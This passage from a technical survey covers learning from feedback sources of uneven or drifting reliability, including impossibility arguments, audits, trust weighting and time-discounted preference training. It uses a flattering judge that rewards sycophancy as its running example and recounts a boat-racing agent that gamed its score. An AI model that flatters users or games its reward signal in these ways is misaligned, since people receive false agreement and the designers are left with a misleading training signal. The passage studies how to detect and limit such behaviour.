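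Taking the median, a common defence against outliers, is no safer. In another simulation by Ghasemi and Crowley, two of the ten sources were honest, three were truthful in only half of the contexts, and five scored every action near 1.0. A learner that followed the median did worse than one that followed the mean.

The two-world argument shows that in some cases no way of combining the sources' reports can guarantee good decisions. It describes two worlds in which the reports are identical but the best action differs. A learner that sees only the reports behaves the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one.

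The idea is older than its use for context-dependent reliability. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) considered a crowd in which fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could then behave exactly like the reliable ones, but with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the ratings alone which group was reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well a learner can do with a single source that may report false rewards. For any true reward $R$, the paper constructs a mirror world with true reward $1-R$ and a different pattern of false reports, so that the learner observes the same rewards in both. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds sum to a constant, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If every pattern of false reports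 is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

### A sound version of the two-world argument

Ghasemi and Crowley, in their paper on contextual trust, apply the argument to contexts where biased sources outnumber honest ones. The proof in the version circulating in July 2026 has a flaw, because a learner that knew it was in one of the proof's two worlds could choose correctly without an audit by checking whether any source dissents. The honest minority prefers $a_1$ in one world and $a_2$ in the other, while the biased majority prefers $a_2$ in both. When $a_2$ is best, the majority's reports are true and all the sources agree, but in the other world the minority dissents.

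Making the majority reverse its ranking whenever the truth reverses doesn't repair the proof, because a learner that knew the majority was biased could do the opposite of what it recommended. The printed proof also relies on considering each source's reports separately, with honest and biased roles assigned at random, but over many rounds the learner can see which sources vote together.

A sound version needs two groups of sources, equal in size, that rank two actions in opposite orders. Any other sources report the same thing in both worlds. The following example has ten sources and a disputed political question.

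| Sources | Score for correcting the user | Score for agreeing | World 1: user wrong | World 2: user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (two sources) | 0.8 | 0.3 | Truthful | Biased |
| Group 2 (two sources) | 0.3 | 0.8 | Biased | Truthful |
| The other six | 1.0 | 1.0 | Biased | Biased |

The true rewards are 0.8 and 0.3 in World 1, and 0.3 and 0.8 in World 2. Every source gives the same scores in both worlds, with the same noise, so the learner's choices have the same distribution in both. If the learner corrects the user with probability $q$, it loses $(1-q)\Delta$ on average in World 1 and $q\Delta$ in World 2. These losses sum to $\Delta$, so in at least one of the worlds the learner loses an average of at least $\Delta/2 = 0.25$ per disputed round.

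If a share $\mu$ of all cases is in dispute, latent regret is at least $\frac12\Delta\mu T$ in at least one of the two worlds. Ghasemi and Crowley give $\frac14$ instead of $\frac12$ because of an arithmetic error. The bound holds for the mean, the median, Dawid-Skene and any other method that uses only the reports. Telling the learner that exactly two of the ten sources are truthful would not help, since that is true in both worlds.

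### Assumptions that escape it

An honest majority rules out one of the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues prove that if more than $2q$ observers report a value without noise and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, a majority vote recovers the truth. With exactly $2q$ observers, the vote can tie and the two-world problem returns. The majority must be honest on the disputed cases, because a panel that is mostly right on average can still be mostly wrong about a particular topic, such as politics.

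A learner can also check the other sources against one it knows is reliable, regardless of the size of the majority. If the opposing groups differ in size, knowing how many sources are truthful is also enough. For example, when three sources oppose seven and the learner knows that exactly three are truthful, it should follow the three. But it's hard to see how a learner would know that number without already having checked the sources.

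Limiting the size of the bias also avoids the problem. A source reverses the order of two actions only if its biases on them differ by more than $\Delta$, so if no bias exceeds $\Delta/2$ in size, every source ranks the actions correctly on average. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar limit and noted that all of their motivating examples violate it. The flattering judge also violates it, because its biases are −0.4 and +0.6 on answers whose true values differ by 0.5.

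A learner that assumes each source is equally reliable in every context could carry its trust in a source over from arithmetic to politics, but the flattering judge violates this assumption too.

Prior knowledge helps on average. If users are wrong on 90% of disputed questions, a learner that always corrects them loses an average of 0.05 per round in the example, though it still loses 0.5 whenever the user is right. But the prior has to help the learner identify which feedback is false. Everitt and colleagues showed that a learner that starts from a prior and tries to infer the true reward can still have nearly the maximum possible regret per step, even when the observed reward is false in at most two states, because nothing it observes reveals which states those are.

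The method for detecting dishonest annotators in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) requires honest annotators to be better than random and to make errors independently given the true label. There must also be more than $K^2$ of them, where $K$ is the number of classes, so ten classes need over a hundred honest annotators. The method assumes that adversaries see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. These assumptions still allow an equally large group to consistently report a second, false set of labels. The number of adversaries the method can tolerate depends on what additional information it has.

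### Outcomes seen later

Some reports can be checked against what happens afterwards. Everitt and colleagues recount an experiment by Amodei and Clark in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. Comparing the score, which was the feedback source, with the race results showed that the score was misleading.

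In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so if the reported reward is too high, the agent has nothing to check it against. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this problem when it also learns about the state from another source, such as a supervisor's evaluation. A later outcome can also serve as a check, but as with majority voting, either the outcome must be known to be reliable or there must be enough separate observations to outvote the false ones.

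The main assumption is that the outcome tracks the true reward. Suppose a developer checks the flattering judge against whether users still use the assistant a month later. If users enjoy flattery, those who received it will stay, and retention will match the judge's scores. Retention would look like independent evidence, but it would have the same bias as the judge. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, since the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

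The learner must also be able to connect an outcome to particular reports. From a lost race, it can tell that something was wrong with the score, but not which of the many rewards for hitting targets was to blame. The learner sees outcomes only for actions it took, so an assistant that always agrees never finds out how its corrections would have turned out. If the judge's reliability drifts, an outcome that arrives after a month is evidence of how reliable the judge was a month ago.

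Many cases have no outcome that could settle them. If a user asks whether a bill will pass, the vote will test the answer, but no event will test an answer about whether the bill is fair. What the learner finds out about the judge from political forecasts applies to other political questions only if the judge is equally reliable on both, and a flattering judge might be more careful when the facts will later be known.

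### Audits and fixed rules

A single noise-free audit of the disputed question distinguishes the two worlds by showing which group is truthful. An audit of an arithmetic problem does not help settle this. A few of the developer's own judgments can be enough to identify the reliable raters in a large crowd. In the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, reliable raters form a large cluster because they roughly agree about which items are best. If 20% of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The developer rates some randomly chosen items and picks the cluster that best fits those ratings. The number of items the developer must rate does not grow with the size of the crowd.

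Auditing a source's answers relies on the assumptions that the audited answer is correct and that the source is as reliable on unaudited cases as on audited ones. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that questions with known answers make little sense for tasks such as translating a paragraph, where different answers can be equally good. Their method uses judgments made after the raters have finished. These judgments can be noisy but must be right on average.

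An audit can also make a biased source look reliable. In Ghasemi and Crowley's contextual model, an audit returns 1 if the chosen action was good and 0 if it was not, and a source passes if its score is close to the audit's result. A source that scores everything near 1.0 therefore passes whenever the learner has chosen well, so if the learner chooses well 90% of the time, the source passes 90% of its audits. The guarantee for CESA-LinUCB, their algorithm for learning trust from audits, assumes that in every context an audit is more likely than not to indicate a source's reliability correctly. Such a source violates that assumption. In their simulation, the algorithm still learned to give such sources little weight.

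The flattering judge benefits in the same way. When the user is right, agreeing is the better answer, and the audit confirms the judge's high score. Suppose users are wrong on one in ten political questions, the assistant always agrees, and 5% of rounds are audited. Then only one political round in 200 produces an audit that counts against the judge. Choosing audits by topic wouldn't solve this, because the topic doesn't show whether the user is wrong.

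Fixed rules take less work than audits because a program can apply them to every case they cover. Ghasemi and Crowley call them axioms and give safety constraints and logical facts as examples. In one of their experiments, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50, and a "candy" square worth nothing. Biased sources, which make up 80% of the total, score the candy at +10 and the lava at −1. The rule gives the lava's true value, so each visit to the lava reveals a 49-point error in a biased source's score, which is easy to detect.

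Checking sources against the rule works because the sources that are wrong about the candy are also wrong about the lava. If the rule covers only lava, a source that scored lava correctly but candy falsely would pass every check, keep its trust weight and continue to draw the agent to the candy. The proof that ESA, the algorithm in this experiment, shifts its trust to truthful sources assumes that biased sources deviate from the rule by some fixed margin more than truthful ones do. A source that is wrong only about candy deviates no more than a truthful one, so it doesn't meet that assumption.

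### Signals inside the learner

A learner with no trusted answers might still look for signs of bad feedback in its own training. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this called Monitor-Trust-Regulator. The framework gives a trust weight to each experience, such as an action and the reward that followed, and doesn't compare separate sources. It assumes that misleading feedback disturbs learning in a way that truthful feedback, even when noisy, does not.

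The monitor tracks three quantities over the last 50 updates:

- Policy drift is how far the policy's action probabilities move between updates.
- Action consensus is how consistently the policy prefers the same action in a given state.
- Entropy variance is how much the policy's uncertainty fluctuates.

Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator sorts these measurements into two clusters, one stable and one unstable. The trust weight $w(u)$ of an experience $u$ is the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster. The regulator multiplies the experience's effect on the policy's parameters $\theta$ by that weight:

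$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,w(u_t)\,\nabla L(u_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Trust changes more slowly than the policy so that a few odd rewards don't alter trust. Zhang and colleagues found that frequent updates made the weights noisy, and rare updates made the weights slow to respond when reliability changed. An experience with low trust still has some effect and can regain its weight later.

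They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main test, each reward had a 0.3 probability of being replaced by a random value. In a harder test, this happened only when the robot was in certain states.

| Corrupted rewards | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In any state | PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
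| In any state | PPO with trust from policy drift only | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
| In any state | PPO with trust from drift and entropy variance | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| In certain states | PPO | 1,054.0 | 181.6 | Not reported |
| In certain states | PPO with trust weights | 1,914.3 | 158.4 | Not reported |

In the main test, mean return rose by about 50 points, which is less than half of either standard deviation, and each method had only five runs. The improvement in the worst case is more convincing. When corruption depended on the state, mean return rose by 82%.

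But neither test involved a source that consistently prefers the wrong action. Replacing 30% of the rewards in every state with random values of mean $c$ makes the average reported reward $0.7R^*+0.3c$. This shrinks the differences between actions but keeps their order, so maximising the reported reward still leads to the best policy. Replacing rewards only in certain states can make those states look better or worse than they are, but better actions still have higher average rewards than worse ones in the same state.

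A third test more closely resembled a biased source. The experimenters reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training and then restored the true rewards. Trust fell at first and recovered later. They show only the trust weights for this test, so it's unclear whether the lower trust kept the robot from learning the wrong behaviour.

Their experiment with image labels gives a reason for doubt. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The network's uncertainty fell quickly despite these consistently wrong labels. It stayed low after the labels were corrected, while accuracy recovered to about 98%. Zhang and colleagues report that uncertainty distinguishes the mislabelled period from the clean one with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But uncertainty usually falls during training anyway, so it could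 separate early steps from late ones even if no labels were wrong.

*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) uses a different signal, the variance of the learner's prediction errors. Trust rises slowly while the variance is below its recent average and falls quickly when it is above. The signal depends partly on the reported reward, because a prediction error is the difference between a prediction and a target that includes that reward, although the paper describes the signal as depending only on the learner's internal predictions. If a source is consistently wrong, the learner comes to predict its reports well, so the variance falls and trust rises. A truthful human rater with noisy scores keeps the variance high. Trust in that rater may even decline, because trust falls faster than it rises when the variance fluctuates by chance. The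 paper's collapse experiments do not test the effect of a consistently biased source, because they reverse some of the learner's own update signals instead.

### Whether internal signals escape the impossibility

In the two-world argument, the learner receives the same reports in both worlds. Its parameters, policy drift and uncertainty depend only on those reports, the cases it sees and its own random choices. The trust weights computed from these quantities therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and the learner can't use them to tell which group is truthful.

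In a two-action example, one action is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, but the source swaps the two values in its reports throughout training. A learner that starts with no preference moves towards the worse action exactly as fast as it would have moved towards the better one under truthful reports. Its drift, consensus and entropy are the same in either case, so the monitor assigns the source the same trust.

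Monitor-Trust-Regulator is compatible with the impossibility argument because Zhang, Yao and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of corruption they tested. They say that internal signals may carry no usable information when an adversary adapts to the learner. A key open question, in their view, is when such signals are informative enough. The two-world argument gives part of the answer. Internal signals can help when feedback is erratic or conflicts with other feedback, but not when a consistent bias would produce the same training history as the truth.

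A learner can overcome this limit by using information from elsewhere. A language model may have learned in earlier training that the user's claim is false, which it could not have learned from the flattering judge's scores. This knowledge is then another source of uncertain reliability. In a design like DeepSeek's, where the same network answers and judges, it may also share the judge's errors.

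## Estimating a reliability that moves

Audits and later outcomes let a learner score some of a source's reports as right or wrong. When the source's accuracy drifts, the learner has to decide how much of that record to keep.

### Counts that forget

The simplest record is a count of successes, $\alpha$, and failures, $\beta$. Subjective logic, a method for modelling trust under uncertainty, converts these counts into a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$ that sum to one. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, use the following version to train an agent on feedback from several people:

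$$b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+2},\qquad d=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta+2}$$

Trust in the source is $b+au$, where the base rate $a$ is the trust it gets before any evidence. With $a=0.5$, trust equals $(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+\beta+2)$, the mean of a Beta distribution (a standard way to describe an unknown probability) that is uniform before any evidence. Eight successes and two failures give a trust of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while eighty successes and twenty failures give 0.79 and 0.02.

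Guo and colleagues have no true answers, so they score each trainer against a weighted consensus. If the consensus gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, everyone who chose the first gains 0.6 of a success and everyone else gains 0.6 of a failure. These counts never decay. That suited their test, which used 50 simulated trainers with fixed accuracies, but when a source changes, a long record makes its estimated reliability slow to adjust.

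To forget, the learner multiplies both counts by a number $\lambda$ slightly below one before adding each new score $s$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\lambda\alpha+s,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\lambda\beta+(1-s)$$

In the earlier example, a learner with a running average kept following rater A for about 1,080 rounds after A's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. If the learner can score every report and sets $\lambda=0.98$, its estimate of A drops below the critical 69% after about 35 rounds, and it makes three or four extra errors instead of 108.

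Forgetting makes the estimate noisier than necessary when a rater's reliability is constant. The two counts can never total more than $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 50 here, so the estimate keeps fluctuating no matter how long the record is. For a rater whose reliability stays at 72%, the estimate would fall below 69% about a third of the time, and the learner would then wrongly let B and C outvote that rater. This lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point, because the two ways of voting are almost equally good near the threshold.

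The learner must also choose whether to apply $\lambda$ at every scored report or at every round. Applying it at every round makes uncertainty grow while nobody is checking the source. After 100 rounds without a score, a total count of 50 shrinks to 6.6, and uncertainty rises from 0.04 to 0.23. Trust in a 90% source falls from 0.88 to 0.81, toward the base rate, even though there is no new evidence against it.

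### How long the memory should be

A sliding window keeps only the last $W$ scores and weights them equally. Its error has two parts. The average of $W$ scores has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt W$, which it reaches when the source is right half the time. The average score in the window is also about $W/2$ reports old, so if accuracy moves steadily by $v$ per scored report, the estimate trails the truth by about $vW/2$. A longer window reduces the noise and increases the lag:

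$$E(W)\approx\frac{0.5}{\sqrt W}+\frac{vW}{2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and its error:

$$W^*=(2v)^{-2/3},\qquad E(W^*)=\tfrac34(2v)^{1/3}$$

Suppose a source's accuracy changes by 0.1 percentage points per round. If the learner can score only some rounds, the accuracy changes more between scores.

| Share of rounds scored | Drift per scored report | Best window | Noise | Lag | Total error |
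|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 63 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 22 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

An error of 0.26 is very large. If the source's accuracy is between 50% and 100%, a learner that ignored its audits and always assumed 75% would never be off by more than 0.25. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes the noisiest possible source and adds the errors from noise and lag as if they were always in the same direction. With the window chosen to minimize it, the root-mean-square error is 0.07 when the learner scores every round and 0.19 when it scores 5% of them. An error of 0.19 is smaller than the fixed guess's worst-case error, but still too large to reliably tell a 90% source from a 75% one.

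The error grows with the cube root of $v$, so halving the error takes eight times as many audits. The section on paying for verified answers covers what each audit costs and which rounds are worth auditing.

Forgetting by a constant factor involves the same trade-off. With $\lambda=(W-1)/(W+1)$, it has exactly the same noise and lag as a window of length $W$, so the best window of 63 corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.97$, and the earlier choice of 0.98 corresponds to a window of 99. The two methods respond differently to a sudden change. A window of 99 would take about 50 rounds to stop following A, compared with 35 for the decaying counts, because decay puts more weight on the latest scores. After 99 rounds, the window contains no scores from before the change, while the decaying counts still give them some weight.

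All of this requires a value for $v$, which the learner seldom knows. It can keep several windows at once and compare how well each predicts the next score, but with few audits that comparison is noisy too.

### Sudden changes

A judge's reliability can change abruptly when its developer swaps the underlying model overnight, and a steady drift describes such a change poorly. If the learner is told about the swap, it can reset its counts that day. Otherwise it can run a change detector, which keeps the full record until there is strong evidence of a break and then discards it.

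The cumulative-sum test is a classic way to detect a change. To look for a fall in reliability from 90% to 50%, the learner keeps a running total that starts at zero. A wrong report is five times as likely after the fall as before it, so it adds $\log 5$, or 1.61. A right report is more likely before the fall, so it subtracts 0.59. The learner resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and declares a change when it reaches a threshold.

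With a threshold of 7, the test detects A's drop in accuracy after roughly 14 scored reports, compared with 35 for forgetting. A source that stays 90% accurate triggers a false alarm at most once every 1,100 reports on average, and the estimates stay precise between alarms. But if the learner scores only 5% of rounds, collecting 14 reports takes about 280 rounds, and after the alarm the learner has almost no information about the source's new accuracy.

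The test is also slow to detect gradual change. While A's accuracy is above 73%, the total tends to fall, so a decline of 0.001 per report can continue for nearly 170 reports before the total begins to trend upward. Windows and decay handle gradual change better.

### Filters

Bayesian filters replace the single estimate with a probability distribution over the source's current accuracy. The distribution widens as time passes, since the source may have changed, and narrows with each scored report. A scored report shifts the distribution further when the distribution is wider.

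Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, developed a variant of the particle filter for this purpose. A particle filter represents the distribution by many weighted guesses, called particles, and in its standard form it repeats four steps:

1. Move every particle by a small random amount, to allow for drift since the last report.
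2. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. A particle with accuracy $p$ gets a factor of $p$ if the source was right and $1-p$ if it was wrong.
3. Rescale the weights to sum to one. Their weighted average is the expected accuracy.
4. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that the filter concentrates on plausible values.

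Three particles at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with equal weights give an expected accuracy of 0.70. A correct report raises it to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.61. The wrong report has more effect because it was less expected.

Donmez and colleagues wanted to track an annotator's accuracy without known answers. A filter can do this by using the other annotators' reports to estimate the probability that this annotator's report was right. If there is an 80% chance that the report was wrong, the expected accuracy falls to 0.66, instead of the 0.61 it would fall to if the report were known to be wrong. If the probability is 50%, every particle's weight is multiplied by the same factor, so the accuracy estimate doesn't change. This method requires the other annotators to be mostly right, as in Dawid and Skene's model.

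The framework also uses the expected accuracies to decide whom to ask next. Donmez and colleagues report that it followed annotators' true accuracy quite well and significantly outperformed a baseline that asked everyone and took the majority vote. Their evidence is entirely simulated, according to Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, who argue that real crowd workers do not behave as the filter assumes. It models a hidden skill level $x_t$ as a random walk, $x_t=x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, with the same fixed settings for everyone. Jung and colleagues fit two parameters to each worker instead:

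$$x_t=c+\phi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

The chance of a correct label is the logistic function of skill, $x_t$. The random walk is the special case $c=0$, $\phi=1$, in which skill has no usual level to return to. When $\phi$ is between −1 and 1, skill settles around $c/(1-\phi)$.

They illustrate the difference with two workers who each got five of ten labels right. Alice alternated between right and wrong, while Bob began with four mistakes and finished with four correct answers. A running average estimates both workers' accuracy at 50%. Decaying counts with $\lambda=0.8$ and no base rate give 73% for Bob and 44% for Alice. Bob's estimate is sensible, but Alice's pattern suggests that her next label will be right. A negative $\phi$ captures this alternation. For Bob, Jung and colleagues suggest $c=0.1$ and $\phi=0.9$. With these values, a worker who starts at 27% accuracy moves towards 73%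 in the long run.

Their data came from 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to searches, with an average of 163 labels each. They report that the model predicted whether a worker's next label would be correct better than the worker's running accuracy did. Running accuracy weights all past scores equally, so this result shows that the order of the scores carries information. It doesn't show whether a model with two fitted parameters predicts better than a simple average of recent scores.

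Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, extended the filter from one accuracy to a full error matrix. Each entry's log-odds follow a random walk, and the filter stores their mean $\eta$ and variance $r$. At each new report it adds a drift variance $q$ to $r$ and converts the result into counts:

$$\alpha=\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{r},\qquad \beta=\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{r}$$

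The filter then adds one to the appropriate count and converts back. This procedure is a form of forgetting. An estimate of 90% with $r=0.2$ is equivalent to 50 successes and 5.6 failures. A drift variance of 0.05 raises $r$ to 0.25 and cuts the counts to 40 and 4.4, a loss of 20%. With a fifth as much evidence, $r$ would be 1 and the same drift would remove only 5%. The filter therefore removes a larger share of a long record, where old evidence would otherwise outweigh the new, while constant forgetting removes the same share of every record.

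The filter also adjusts the drift variance $q$ after each report. A report that makes the source's output harder to predict raises $q$ for the next step, and one that makes it easier to predict sets $q$ to zero. For an accurate source, therefore, only mistakes shorten the filter's memory.

The true classes are usually unknown, so Simpson and colleagues alternate between estimating them and estimating the error matrices, much as Dawid and Skene did. They also run a second pass backwards through the data, which refines each estimate using later reports, so it can't help a learner that must act immediately.

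They applied the model to Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, where volunteers judge whether telescope images show possible supernovae. They plot how the estimated error matrices of four volunteers changed over time. Each volunteer had classified between about 21,000 and 30,000 candidates. One changed mainly near the start, another drifted steadily away from giving the top score, a third changed sharply and later returned to almost the same behaviour, and the last shifted suddenly and then remained stable. They attribute part of the early movement to the filter moving away from its starting assumptions, and say some small fluctuations may come from unusually easy images. The long trends look more like real change, but the project's instructions and interface were also changing, which could have altered a volunteer's error matrix.

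### When the topics change and the source does not

A change in the mix of cases can look almost exactly like drift in a judge's reliability. Suppose the flattering judge from the running example is right 95% of the time on arithmetic and 55% on politics, and neither figure changes. While arithmetic makes up 80% of cases, the judge's overall accuracy is 87%. If the mix shifts steadily over 240 rounds until politics makes up 80%, overall accuracy falls to 63%, a drop of 0.001 per round.

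A learner that tracks a single reliability will treat the judge as declining and, by the formula above, keep a window of about 63 scores. Its estimate then settles at 63%, which is wrong for both topics. In a log-odds vote, the judge's weight should be 2.94 on arithmetic and 0.20 on politics, but the learner uses 0.53 for both. The learner has also discarded most of the arithmetic scores, which were still valid and would be useful when arithmetic questions return.

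The change in average accuracy splits into two parts. If $s_k$ is the share of cases in context $k$ and $p_k$ the source's accuracy there, with primes for the later period, then

$$\bar p'-\bar p=\sum_k (s'_k-s_k)\,p_k+\sum_k s'_k\,(p'_k-p_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is drift. In this example the first sum is −0.24 and the second is zero. A learner that keeps separate counts for each topic can compute both, and if the second is close to zero, it does not need to forget older data.

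*Modeling Annotator Expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper that the logistic model of annotator accuracy builds on, showed experimentally that an annotator's expertise can differ across the items of a real task.

Separate counts for each topic need much more data, however. Estimating an accuracy with a standard error of 0.05 takes up to 100 scores, so ten topics take up to 1,000 scores, or 20,000 rounds if the learner audits a random 5% of rounds. A topic that accounts for 1% of cases would need 200,000 rounds to collect 100 scores.

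The shortage of scores does more harm if the source is also drifting. With ten equally common topics, each topic is scored a tenth as often, so a drift of 0.001 per round becomes 0.01 between scores on the same topic. Even when the learner can score every round, the total error rises from 0.09 to 0.20. When it can audit only 5% of rounds, the error exceeds 0.5 and the estimates are useless.

Sharing evidence between contexts reduces the amount of data needed. A logistic model does this by assuming that each feature changes the log-odds of a correct judgment by the same amount in every context. A Gaussian process is more flexible because it assumes only that similar cases have similar accuracy. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) cites a comparison by Wenger and colleagues in which the Gaussian process was the more effective of the two. For a judge that changes between releases,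 the learner could also assume that each topic keeps a fixed offset from a common level and that only this level moves. Every score, on any topic, would then help track the drift, but the assumption would fail if a release improved accuracy on arithmetic and worsened it on politics.

Separate counts also help only with features the learner can observe, and the topic doesn't reveal whether the user is wrong. If a rumour spreads and more users arrive with the same false belief, the judge's accuracy on politics will fall even though its bias function stays the same. A learner that can't detect the rumour does better to forget old scores, because recent ones at least reflect its current users.

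### When the right answer changes

The true reward can also change while a source's reliability stays the same. A rater who gave an answer about a tax deadline 0.9 last year and gives the same answer 0.2 this year may have been right both times if the deadline changed. What counts as a good answer can also change because people's preferences do.

New reports conflict with old ones both when a source has become worse and when the target has moved, but the remedies are nearly opposite. If the source has become worse, its old reports are still good training data and its recent ones are suspect, so the learner should forget the old scores that made the source look reliable. If the target has moved, the recent reports are right and the old ones are out of date, so the learner should discount the old reports as training data but has no reason to trust the source less.

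The reports alone can't always show whether the true reward or the source has changed. An unbiased source's report will fall by 0.2 if the true reward for an answer falls by 0.2, but also if the reward stays the same and the source acquires a bias of −0.2. Auditing an old case again can settle the question. If the trusted result is different from last time, the true reward has changed. If it is the same but the source no longer agrees with it, the source has changed. Several sources shifting at once is weaker evidence that the true reward has changed, since language-model judges may share a base model or a training method that makes them shift together.

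Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, designed a training method for preferences that change. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without fitting a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats every pair alike, so old preferences that no longer hold act as label noise. The modified version, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on a pair from time $t_i$ by a discount that depends on its age at the current time $T$:

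$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i,a'_i)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer $a_i$ over the rejected one $a'_i$ than the original model did, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\gamma=0.95$, a pair loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. Son and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a simplified class of policies, assuming they know a limit on the total change in preferences, called a variation budget.

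NS-DPO was tested on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, with simulated drift. One experiment spread 10,000 training pairs over 100 time steps. The reward model PairRM chose the preferred answers before a change point, and another, ArmoRM, chose them afterwards and in the test. When the two disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted the current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods without a discount, because the discount gives recent pairs more weight. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the pairs carry current preferences, but $\gamma=0.95$ gives them about 65% of the total weight. The discount made little difference when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when nothing changed.

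The result was similar when preferences changed gradually. Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues and shifted the preferred answers step by step from American opinion towards German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60%, against about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, didn't meaningfully help.

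In smaller synthetic tests, a sliding window eventually did about as well as the discount but took more training steps, and any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy. These results suggest that the choice of memory doesn't need to be precise, although each test had 20 new comparisons at every step. In another experiment on helpful and harmless answers, the researchers set $\gamma$ with a formula that includes the time of the change, which a developer would rarely know in advance.

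NS-DPO cannot check whether newer labels are better. In the first experiment, one reward model replaced another as the source of labels, and this counts as a change in preferences only because Son and colleagues treated the later model's choices as correct. If the later model, ArmoRM, had been the less reliable of the two, the same discount would have trained the language model on ArmoRM's mistakes and given less weight to the better labels.

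## Weighting all the sources at once

A filter estimates each source's accuracy, but the learner still has to turn the estimates into trust weights. The log-odds vote does that well only if the sources err independently. Under full feedback, where every source reports in every round, the learner can skip the estimates. Whenever a trusted answer arrives, it can score all the sources on that case and cut each one's weight according to its error. The guarantee for this method holds however the sources' errors are related.

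### Hedge and its guarantee

Hedge, the best-known multiplicative-weights algorithm, starts all $M$ sources at weight 1. In round $t$, source $m$ has a loss $\ell_{m,t}$ between 0 and 1, such as the distance between its score and the trusted answer, and Hedge updates its weight:

$$w_{m,t+1}=w_{m,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{m,t}},\qquad p_{m,t}=\frac{w_{m,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}}$$

The share $p_{m,t}$ is the trust weight, and $\eta$ sets how sharply Hedge lowers a source's weight for its errors. The learner's loss is the weighted average $\sum_m p_{m,t}\ell_{m,t}$. For absolute or squared error, averaging the reports with these weights gives a loss no larger than that average.

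The proof bounds the total weight $W_t$ from above and below. It starts at $M$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities confined to an interval, limits how much of it can survive a round:

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_m p_{m,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{m,t}}\le\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_m p_{m,t}\ell_{m,t}+\frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big)$$

If $L$ is the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds, then $\ln W_{T+1}\le\ln M-\eta L+\eta^2T/8$. The total weight is also at least the weight of the best single source, whose total loss is $L^*$, so $\ln W_{T+1}\ge-\eta L^*$. Combining the two gives

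$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\frac{T\ln M}{2}}\quad\text{when}\quad\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln M}{T}}$$

For five sources and 10,000 rounds, static regret is at most 90, or 0.009 per round. With a thousand sources, the bound rises only to 186. Both bounds require a trusted answer in every round. If the learner audits a random 5% of rounds, the bound on expected regret over all rounds grows by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, to about 400 for five sources.

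The bound concerns how accurately the sources scored the answers the assistant actually gave. It does not cover how the assistant would have turned out if it had trained on the best source alone, because different scores would have led to different answers.

### Epistemic Source Alignment

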